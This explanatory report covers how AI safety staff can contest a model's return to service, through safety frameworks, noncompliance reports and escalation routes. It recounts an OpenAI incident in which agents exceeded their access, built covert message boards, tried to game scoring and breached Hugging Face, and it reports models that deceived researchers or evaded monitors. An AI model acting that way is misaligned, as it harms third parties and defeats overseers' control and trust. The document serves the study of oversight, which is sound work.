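# How AI safety staff can contest a model's return to service

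## What does it mean to oppose a model's return to service?

AI companies usually use a new model on their own projects before they sell it. At either stage, staff may find that the model behaves badly, for instance by giving a false account of what it has done or evading the software that monitors it. The company can then restrict, pause or withdraw the model. The model returns to service if the company decides, after more training and tests, to let its own engineers, its customers or both use it again. The safety staff, who test models and study how they fail, sometimes disagree with that decision. If executives hear an objection and go ahead anyway, the objector can drop the matter or take it further.

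### Why companies withdraw models and bring them back

A developer may worry about what a model can do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, or about how it tends to act. The developer can often contain a dangerous ability by filtering users' requests. Deception is harder to contain, since the developer relies partly on the model's reports of its work. A behavioural red line is conduct that a company or a law treats as reason to stop using a model, such as deceiving the developer or evading monitoring.

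In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become less truthful with users about what it had done and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Pearl reported this in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (2026), drawing on a Wall Street Journal article and its interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems. Pearl saw signs of a model that did its work badly, but none of a model "going rogue". OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

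A company that withdraws a model may later restore it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to an unreleased model, built to work alone for long periods, after the model got around restrictions on its actions. Staff turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. They then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. The company judged the ones they missed to be minor and restored limited access. OpenAI cautioned in a footnote that, because of randomness, the model will not necessarily attempt the same thing twice in a replay. It did not say whether anyone on its staff had objected.

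### What a safety framework is

A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing, restricting and releasing its most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023 and calls it the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on the idea. The frameworks themselves remain voluntary, as Anthropic says of its own in the first line of the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

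Companies often address their legal duties in a separate document. OpenAI (2026) explains how it meets Californian and European requirements in its Frontier Governance Framework, and notes that its main safety framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law. A company that skips a test may therefore have broken its own promise, a legal duty, or both, and an objector needs to know which.

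Frameworks cover what models can do more fully than how they behave. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets formal thresholds for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Deception and sabotage of safeguards belong to a lower tier of "research categories", which have no thresholds. They count once a model has crossed a capability threshold, when the company must argue that its safeguards would hold up against them. One permitted argument is that the model shows "sufficiently minimal" signs of deception or scheming, but how much is sufficiently minimal is left to judgement.

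Companies also rewrite these documents often, so a rule that applied when a company withdrew a model may have changed by the time executives want it back. Anthropic issued five versions of the RSP between February and July 2026. In the original RSP, according to GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if adequate protections were not ready in time. Since the February rewrite, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone. OpenAI was preparing a new version of its own framework in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

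### Advice and veto

Safety staff at the leading companies generally have a say in decisions rather than a veto. This means the decision-maker has to hear them but can go ahead without their consent.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence on a model. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones. But the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", meaning that leadership may decide without its participation. Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair. The board of directors may reverse a decision, but this power is weaker than a veto because the model can be running before the board considers the matter.

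Anthropic's 2024 rules, since replaced, followed a similar pattern (Anthropic, 2024). The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive who oversees the RSP, made the final decision on deployment. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision, and the feedback they had received, with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. This gave the board and the Trust a chance to intervene, but the rules did not require their consent.

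An individual researcher ranks far below all of these people. At OpenAI, any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, subject to limits for sensitive information. The summary helps an employee frame an objection, but nobody has to accept that objection.

### One case in two versions

Suppose a company's engineers use a model every day to write and check code. Staff discover that it has been deceiving its developer by giving false accounts of its work to get around monitoring. The company withdraws the model and retrains it, and the deception no longer appears in later tests. Executives want to return the model to ordinary internal use. A safety researcher who knows the test results believes the retraining only taught the model to hide the deception. She tells the executives, and they overrule her.

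Her suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic acknowledges that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. In November 2026 Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported insiders' accounts of advanced internal models that concealed their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy human monitors. None of this shows that the researcher is right about her own company's model. One would expect a clean test result whether the model has really changed or has learned when it is being watched.

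In the first version of the case, the company skipped a test that its safety framework required before the model's return. The researcher can make a breach objection, which is a claim that the return breaks a written rule, either the company's own or a law. In the second version, the company took every required step, so she can make only a risk objection, which is a claim that the return is too dangerous even though it breaks no written rule.

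She may fear the model equally in both versions, and a breach is a poor measure of danger. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several lapses under its first RSP, which its policy page still lists (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It responded to the late evaluations partly by lengthening the permitted interval from three months to six.

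### The ladder of routes

The researcher has five main routes, which run from the closest to the decision to the furthest from it.

1. Her manager, and through the manager the heads of the safety team. This is the quickest route, and it needs no form or legal advice. The managers may already have lost the same argument.
2. A noncompliance report, meaning a formal internal report that the company has not followed its own safety framework. At Anthropic such reports go by default to the RSO. OpenAI receives them under its Raising Concerns Policy.
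3. The board of directors, the only body inside the company that can overrule the chief executive.
4. Government. A report to an official may count as a protected disclosure, one for which the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it. California's SB 53 offers protection of this kind to some AI staff. The punishment that such laws forbid is retaliation: dismissal, demotion or any other penalty imposed on someone for raising a concern.
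5. The press, or resignation, or both together. Neither a newspaper nor a former employee has any power over the model, so this route works only through embarrassment and outside pressure.

She can use these routes in any order, and may use several at once. People tend to start with the earlier routes because the later ones put confidential information at risk and are hard to take back. The later routes are also slower, and speed matters a great deal because a return to internal use needs no launch date or public announcement, so engineers could be using the model again the same afternoon.

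Some staff go to the press. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills, who reported that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be safely released, and that employees feared executives would choose profit over safety. In response, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

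### Why a skipped test is easier to contest

Most of these routes suit version one better, largely because the complaint is easier to settle. A compliance officer, a director or a state official can check the records to see whether a test took place, without understanding how retraining changes a model. In version two, the same person would have to decide whether the researcher or the executives had interpreted the evidence correctly, and the executives will have their own experts.

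The companies' internal channels focus on violations of their safety frameworks. The December 2025 version of Anthropic's policy on noncompliance reports covered only suspected departures from the RSP, as AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, pointed out. In March 2026 Anthropic published an update that also lets employees make informal inquiries, but these too concern possible violations. OpenAI's policy is broader because it lets employees raise concerns about violations of the framework "or about its implementation", so a researcher in version two could try to argue that the advisory group had set the bar for deception too low. However, OpenAI commits to investigating and correcting only noncompliance.

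One weakness of a breach objection is that the company can fix the breach. If the researcher objects that nobody ran the test, the company can run it. If the model passes, she has gained some delay and one more piece of evidence, and her original worry is now a risk objection. A skipped test can therefore get her a hearing more easily than it can get the model withdrawn permanently.

The balance between the two kinds of objection also depends on how companies draft their rules. Breaches are clear when a framework names specific tests, but when it asks for a convincing argument, people can dispute whether the argument convinces. Companies have been moving toward rules of the second kind. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement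 learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. If companies applied a similar rule to a model's return, a missing document would be an obvious breach, but a thin or over-optimistic one would leave the researcher roughly where she is in version two.

Executives are free to accept a risk objection. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it may pause development whenever it sees fit, even where the RSP does not require it. But because such a pause is optional, the researcher cannot force the company to make one.

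### Why the company may be right to overrule her

The objecting researcher may be wrong. Her suspicion that retraining has only hidden a behaviour is very hard to disprove, because she can say of any clean result that the behaviour is still hidden. Executives who always accepted this suspicion could never bring a model back, however thorough the repair. They may fairly ask her what evidence would change her mind, and if she can name a test, running it is probably the best outcome for both sides.

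Another argument for a restricted return to service is that it can help show whether the researcher is right. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that limited, monitored use exposes failures that testing misses. This argument depends on how good the monitoring is, and in her case the original problem was that the model got around monitoring. The argument is much stronger if the company has changed the monitor as well as the model.

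Safety staff also disagree among themselves, so executives who decided to always follow their advice would still have to choose whose advice to follow. Some of the insiders who spoke to Mills thought the problem of controlling the most advanced models could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new ones entirely.

Competition is a more contested reason to return a model to service. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet. The argument is convenient for any company that wants to proceed, and it is about halting all of a company's development. Leaving one model switched off is a much smaller sacrifice, particularly if engineers can go back to its predecessor, though the sacrifice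 is larger if the model was doing much of the company's research.

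## Did warnings reach the people who restarted OpenAI's tests in July 2026?

OpenAI staff had noticed signs of trouble at least twice before the company restarted a set of cybersecurity tests on July 7, 2026, but the leaders handling the incident did not know what those signs meant. Within a week, AI agents in the restarted tests had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Nobody is known to have objected to the restart, but it is the best documented decision of its kind because OpenAI published a long technical account and let outside researchers examine part of the evidence.

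In the earlier example, a researcher knows about the problem but is overruled. In July, as far as an outsider can tell, nobody argued against restarting the tests. The restart was also not quite a return to service, because OpenAI had stopped the tests to repair a compromised server and does not appear to have considered whether the model itself was fit to use.

### What OpenAI was testing

The tests came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to find and exploit a security flaw in software. OpenAI says in its technical report that it switched off some safeguards during the tests to measure the most its models could do. The models worked as agents, able to take long series of actions on a computer without supervision. Each agent was supposed to work alone inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. But the sandboxes shared an internal server from which agents could install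 software packages.

Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and only a few of its staff used. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model of similar size, played a smaller part. Persistence mattered because agents that could not solve a task tended to look for a way around it, and some of the tasks may be impossible. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever found a solution.

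### The sightings in May and June

In May, agents in several training runs began leaving one another notes on the package server, turning it into what OpenAI calls a message board. By May 26 they had also used the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not identify this team in either of its published accounts, or explain whom the team told and whether it asked for anything to stop.

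On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights on the package server. The next day, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning of the internal network. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and found that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, and the agents continued for another week.

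The people on call during the June alert knew about the message board and still thought the run could continue, which makes it harder to blame the July restart on a lost message. OpenAI does not give their reasons. ExploitGym tests whether models can attack software, so staff may have thought an agent attacking software was carrying out its task. The phrase "not required" also suggests that they looked for a rule obliging them to stop and found none, though a few words in a summary are weak evidence for that.

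### The restart on July 7

The agents used the package server so heavily that it failed late on July 4. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, and responders found an unauthorized account and other signs that agents had taken administrator-level control. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On July 5 and 6, staff removed a shared credential, closed the route the agents had used to gain extra rights, and rebuilt the server. They also reported the flaw to the software's maker. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

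The rebuild cleared the message board as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report. The leaders responsible for the July response were unaware of the board, or at least of what it meant that agents were communicating. This is surprising, since responders had identified the board only eight days before the incident opened. OpenAI's account leaves open whether the June finding never left the on-call staff or reached the leaders as one detail among many.

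Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that OpenAI "gave approval to restart experiments" on July 7, but does not name the person who gave it.

The restart was reasonable as a response to a broken server, because staff had found a serious flaw, fixed it and told the vendor. But they had not changed the model, which had already learned to misuse the server before the repair. OpenAI later reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and for passing information through improvised channels.

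On July 6, somebody who knew about the May sighting could have objected that the problem was unlikely to be a single flaw in a single server. Agents had been improvising message boards for nearly two months, starting in ordinary training, by the time one of them asked the others for a protein database file it could not reach. This would have been an objection about risk, since OpenAI's accounts mention no rule that the restart broke. The obvious request would have been to keep the model switched off until someone had read through the agents' messages to each other.

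### What happened after the restart

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new experiments. According to its timeline, they first connected to the outside internet at 12:06 a.m. on July 8, about three hours after the start of the earliest run METR examined. Agents set up a new message board later that day. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had used the main board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

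The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test would be scored so that they could cheat on it. They gained control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied some private data. METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but none tried to notify a human and very few considered it. OpenAI therefore depended on its security tools and staff to detect the attack.

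Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an intruder had been in its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. OpenAI began investigating only after a security alert on July 19, and on July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face already knew that an attacker had taken some of these credentials. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21, two weeks after the restart.

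In the meantime, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), another unreleased model found material left behind by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access in a separate test on July 19. The model was from the same family as Astra, the product OpenAI was preparing to launch. Withdrawing only the research model would not have been enough, because other models could use what it left behind.

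### Whether anyone objected

There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI opposed the July 7 restart. Neither OpenAI's accounts nor METR's discussion of the restart mentions an objection.

This is fairly weak evidence that nobody objected. OpenAI devoted its report to technical lessons and was still separately reviewing how it had handled the early signs. METR could not report on that handling, because the two organisations had agreed that it would study the agents' behaviour and not OpenAI's own investigation or planned remedies. The outside team spent six days on site and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, mainly about what the agents had done. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected how it drafted the report.

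Several of the researchers told METR that these models had tended to create unauthorized message boards since at least May. Their accounts describe what staff understood by August, but do not show how many of them understood it in the first week of July. OpenAI discovered much of the pattern only in retrospect.

The most likely explanation seems to be simply that the staff who had seen the agents' behaviour in May did not know anyone was deciding whether to restart the tests. The whole decision took about two days. Employees cannot use a noncompliance report or a letter to the board to contest a decision they do not know about.

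It is also uncertain how much a warning would have changed. OpenAI wrote that some signals "should have triggered an earlier response", which is a weaker claim than The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An earlier response might have meant repairing the same server sooner. The June responders knew about the message board and let the run continue. To change the outcome in July, a warning would have had to reach someone with the authority to keep the tests closed and convince them that the agents' behaviour was a reason to do so.

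### How OpenAI stopped and resumed work

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20. By July 23 it had shut down work involving the family of research models and locked away their weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it. Staff found one more copy from the same family still running and shut it down on July 29, nine days after OpenAI blocked ExploitGym.

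The disruption spread to other projects. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused new model training for two weeks, and a spokesperson said the pause had delayed Astra's release. On August 18 the company announced that it was pausing some model work because it had found that Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which had insisted days earlier that its safeguards were solid enough that it did not need to slow down.

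OpenAI resumed work in stages, and by August 26 some research had restarted under new controls while other projects waited for upgrades. The largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, and staff ran smaller experiments to gather evidence about how the models behaved. OpenAI considers each kind of work separately before allowing a model back, and attaches conditions on network access, monitoring and review. For safety staff with doubts, this is considerably better than the July restart, because they can contest several decisions instead of one and each stage produces evidence before the next begins.

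### The new rules on stopping and restarting

OpenAI conceded that weaknesses in escalation had contributed to the incident. It explained that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security, so recognising it can take several specialist teams. In July, for example, responders treated the compromised server as a security problem and solved it, but explaining why agents kept doing this was a job for people who study alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended.

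OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The procedure will define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. OpenAI was still drafting parts of the procedure in August, after review through its normal safety governance. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, provides oversight as part of that governance.

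OpenAI now uses automated monitors to check models' reasoning and actions during far more of its research, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff are allowed to end the experiment. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false positive. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

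This rule would probably have changed what happened on June 27 if the alert had counted as severe. The responders that day confirmed that agents were misusing the server and then allowed the run to continue. Under the new rule, confirming an alert is a reason to pause, and staff who want to continue have to show that nothing is wrong. The strict rule applies only to the most severe alerts, so its effect depends on how OpenAI classifies them. OpenAI gives the violation of a critical security boundary as an example of a severe alert, which would seem to cover agents taking over an internal server.

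OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be generous, because the company already knew what the agents had done when it improved its monitors. Even if the estimate is right, the page would have come after the restart, which took place four days before the breach. Better monitoring can help people reverse a bad restart sooner, but they still have to decide whether to restart in the first place.

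The published rules cover restarts in much less detail. OpenAI promised to clarify who approves "restoration", but it did not name the post, set out what evidence the approver needs, or say whether the staff who stopped a run must agree before it resumes. Naming the approver would at least give objectors someone to write to. But the approver would still have to hear about earlier sightings, so OpenAI's less prominent promise about reports from employees may matter more. It says the new procedure will ensure that colleagues assess and escalate misaligned behaviour that employees notice, as well as behaviour that monitors catch. The team's sighting of the message board in May would have been an early test of that promise.

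OpenAI also added a check before use. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, lists "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" among the protections for Astra and similar models, which OpenAI had concluded needed much tighter internal controls. "Blocking" means that staff must complete the evaluation before anyone uses the model. If executives skipped it, an employee could make a breach objection, which nobody seems to have been able to do in July.

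### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In September, warnings from OpenAI's own testing came in time for the company to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) relays reports that the model had failed to follow instructions and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026), citing the New York Times, attributes the cancellation to the model's failure to meet OpenAI's safety standards.

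It is less clear who made the decision, though under the Preparedness Framework the chief executive or a delegate would have had the final say. It is not known whether any executive argued for going ahead, so the case is not evidence of what happens when safety staff and executives disagree.

This warning also fared better for reasons other than the new incident rules. The company schedules tests and a formal decision before a product launch, whereas a few people settled the July restart as an operational matter while repairing a server. Cancelling also did OpenAI relatively little harm, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and customers already had a strong, very recent model. And two months after the Hugging Face breach, the company had good reason to avoid another embarrassment. An executive deciding whether to restore a model that engineers rely on every day would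 have different considerations to weigh.

Some observers expected GPT-6.1 to come back, including Hale (2026), who wrote in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that it would likely be delayed. OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, about seven weeks after the cancellation. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported OpenAI's claim that the new model beat "its predecessor GPT-6 Astra" on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI was therefore comparing it with the last model customers had used, not the cancelled one.

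OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with improvements in professional work, coding, computer use and efficiency, and covers safety and alignment in a later section. The company published a safety report the same day, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), with sections on internal deployment and deception. The launch alone does not show that OpenAI had fixed the fault that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The most useful evidence for a doubtful employee would be a direct comparison of how often each of the two models misreported its work or acted without permission on the same tests.

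The new version number complicates matters for that employee. If GPT-6.2 Astra is the cancelled model with further training, its release was a return to service, and she can ask what the training changed. If OpenAI built it separately, the release was an ordinary launch, and executives can answer her questions about the old model by pointing out that nobody is using it.

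## How does a noncompliance report inside an AI company work?

An employee who hears about a return to service in time, and believes it breaks the company's safety framework, can file a noncompliance report explaining which rule she thinks the company broke. The company then investigates itself. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their procedures for these reports. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not done so by January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

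### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic sets out its procedure in the RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy. Anthropic gave staff a revised version in February 2026 and published it on March 24.

An employee who is unsure whether something breaks the RSP can first ask informally. This is a sensible start for the researcher in version one of the example, where the company skipped a required test, because the RSP leaves a good deal to interpretation and she may be wrong about what it required. But an informal question does not trigger an investigation.

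To get an investigation, she has to make a formal report by email or through an anonymous hotline. Anthropic's Integrity and Compliance team triages the report, and then the RSO or another leader named in the policy investigates it. Under the RSP itself, Anthropic must investigate promptly, document the report and its findings, keep the board informed, and take "appropriate and proportional" corrective action if the report proves correct.

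The RSP does not define "promptly" in days, and it does not suspend a decision during an investigation. If the investigation takes two weeks, engineers can keep using the model in the meantime. Anthropic also chooses how to correct the noncompliance, and could leave the model in service while it runs the missing test.

The policy forbids retaliation against people who report. It also protects an employee who refuses to do work that she reasonably believes violates the RSP. Because she needs only a reasonable belief, she keeps this protection even if the investigator later disagrees with her. This is the part of the procedure most likely to slow a return directly, since somebody has to reconnect the model to the company's systems and that person can refuse. However, a manager can give the task to someone else. The researcher in the example tests models and does not run them, so she may have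 little to refuse beyond signing an evaluation.

It is less clear whether staff could enforce the protection if the company ignored it. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), a first look at the previous version, noted that Anthropic considered internal reports about the RSP to be legally protected, but said the legal basis still needed clarifying. In its later work on OpenAI, AIWI warned that internal policies do not create enforceable rights unless they do so explicitly, and that American technology companies usually employ people on terms that let management dismiss them at its discretion.

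### What changed after December 2025

Anthropic first published the policy in December 2025. In that version, as AIWI described it, anonymous reports went through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, to the RSO, then Jared Kaplan. Reports about the RSO's own behaviour went to Anthropic's president instead. Research partners and outside evaluators also seemed able to use the channel, although AIWI was unsure how far this extended.

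The February revision added the informal route, and Anthropic says it also expanded the reporting channels to match version 3.0 of the RSP. In earlier versions of the RSP, Anthropic promised only a way to notify the RSO anonymously. The July 2026 version gives staff a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board.

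These improvements help someone who distrusts the RSO more than someone who distrusts the chief executive, because an executive who is independent of the RSO can still report to the chief executive. The RSP also doesn't require the board member to be independent of management.

### Investigating one's own decision

Under the current RSP, the RSO still shares the final decision on deployment with the chief executive. The RSO also interprets the RSP and receives reports that someone has broken it. In version one, he may therefore have approved the model's return, decided that the rule did not require the missing test, and then received the researcher's report that the test was required.

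An honest RSO could do all of this and still be a poor judge of the report, because he has already heard the argument and rejected it. The researcher would be wise to state in her report that the RSO approved the return. That makes it much harder to treat the report as a complaint about someone else, which strengthens her case for having a board member receive it.

Sending ordinary reports to the RSO has advantages. He knows the evidence and has the authority to correct a mistake the same day, while an outside investigator might need weeks to learn what a test was for. If a team simply forgot to run a test, the RSO is probably the best person to tell. His involvement is a problem mainly when upholding the report would mean admitting that he had waived or misread a rule.

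Anonymity gives the researcher in the example limited protection. A hotline can conceal her name, but a useful report has to describe the retraining and the missing test, and perhaps half a dozen people know about both. She has also already argued with the executives, so they would guess at once that she wrote it. Anonymity would better protect a colleague who noticed the missing test but stayed out of the argument.

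A breach can also go unreported because few employees have the information to recognise it. Until July 2026, the RSP required Anthropic to share unredacted Risk Reports, its periodic assessments of the danger from its models, with all staff who had regular security clearance. Now Anthropic must share the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, while other cleared staff receive a version with minimal redactions. The company explained that some material is very sensitive and that its workforce is growing. Those are fair reasons for secrecy, but the change reduces the number of people who could notice an omission in the company's account of a model.

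### Whether RSP 3.0 leaves less to breach

The strength of a noncompliance report depends on the rule it cites, and version 3.0 of the RSP, which took effect in February 2026, loosened many of the rules. Anthropic now sets out its plans for improving safety in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls the roadmap's goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and will grade its own progress towards them. Missing a goal is therefore not a breach, provided the company admits it.

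The rule on safeguards matters more for a return to service. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to follow that description or to track and report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later Risk Report. It publishes these reports every three to six months.

Suppose the last Risk Report described a deception test that models must pass before internal use, and Anthropic skipped it when it brought the model back. Under the rule in the previous paragraph, Anthropic could comply by disclosing the omission months later. If the researcher reported it the same afternoon, the RSO could reply that there was no breach yet. The researcher could then cite another line, under which the company should make a strong attempt to ensure that ongoing changes do not significantly increase risk. But that line excludes temporary changes, and the two of them would again be arguing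 about judgement, this time over the word "significantly".

Some duties are easier to check. Anthropic must publish Risk Reports on schedule. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from misaligned behaviour or from automating AI research, than any model it has analysed publicly. The 30 days start only when the company makes that determination, so an employee who thinks it should have done so earlier is again disputing a judgement. If Anthropic had already analysed the withdrawn model, its return might trigger none of these duties.

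Anthropic can also change the rules. The chief executive and the RSO propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company may publish an amendment as late as the day it takes effect. An employee can object that an amendment is unwise, but she cannot report it as noncompliance if the company followed this process. One of the two lessons Anthropic drew from its 2024 lapses was that its policies needed more flexibility.

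Anthropic gave three main reasons for the 2026 rewrite. First, the thresholds for requiring stronger safeguards were more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Second, governments had moved slowly on AI safety. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards it could need later. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". It could have defined the higher safety levels so that compliance was easy, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

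The first of these reasons is a good one, and it suggests that the old rules were less useful to an objector than they seemed. In February 2026, just before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. If the model had crossed it, the company would have had to argue in detail that it had addressed the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic admitted that ruling out this threshold was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. An employee who disagreed could have alleged a breach, but she would have been arguing about how capable the model was, which the company's experts had already decided.

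The other two reasons do not apply well to the example. A company may need help to defend its model weights against a hostile state, but it can run a deception test before its own engineers use a model again, whatever governments and rivals do. Anthropic could stay flexible on the most difficult safeguards and still require a short list of tests before any model returns to service.

Other companies have loosened their promises too. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers, found in the July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that the largest developers had weakened key commitments (covered in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Anthropic still came first, with a C+.

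### Where a risk objection goes at Anthropic

In version two of the example, the researcher has nothing to report under Anthropic's noncompliance policy because the company broke no rule. She isn't protected if she refuses the work either, because that protection depends on a reasonable belief that the work violates the RSP.

Anthropic has other policies, which it has not published. In a survey in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the company said its whistleblowing policy covers credible safety concerns that may not violate any specific policy, including scenarios in which humans lose control of a model. It said the policy also covers pressure to suppress safety concerns. A staff member who objects to a model's return to service because of its risks therefore probably has somewhere to take the objection. Outsiders cannot tell who would hear it or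 what that person would have to do about it.

She may do better to record her objection in feedback on a draft Risk Report. Anthropic asks staff for comments on each draft, particularly on weaknesses in method and gaps in the evidence. The chief executive and the RSO receive the comments before they approve the report, then pass them to the board and the Trust with the final version. Her doubts about the clean test results would fit here because they are largely about method. Of the procedures the leading companies have published, this one comes closest to a way of recording dissent.

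The feedback process is slow, though, and the next Risk Report may be months away. Anthropic has promised to discuss whether some internal deployment decisions made between reports still appear reasonable in light of new information, but only for models whose risks significantly exceed those in an earlier report. Nobody has to answer the researcher's comment or explain to the board why management rejected it.

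### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy makes it much easier to raise a risk objection. The version that took effect in January 2026 defines an "AI Safety Concern" as any good-faith concern that the company's models or products could harm customers, third parties or society (OpenAI, 2026). Its examples include inadequate safeguards and gaps in the launch process. An employee does not have to name a rule the company has broken.

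OpenAI handles these concerns differently from "Misconduct", which covers violations of law and company policy. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator, who gathers documents and interviews those involved. The person who made the report should normally get an update within 30 days.

For a safety concern, OpenAI's Compliance team consults subject experts and asks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. If the team concludes that they did, it may close the matter. Otherwise, it may take the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI sets no deadline for this review, which it says is not a formal investigation.

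The researcher in version two can therefore get a review, but it will probably go against her. The executives had the authority to decide, and they heard her objection before they overruled her. Unless she can identify evidence they lacked, Compliance can find that they made the decision properly without considering whether the model is safe. OpenAI more or less warns her of this. It asks employees who dislike an outcome to consider whether the decision followed sound reasoning and meaningful debate, and adds that if so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong."

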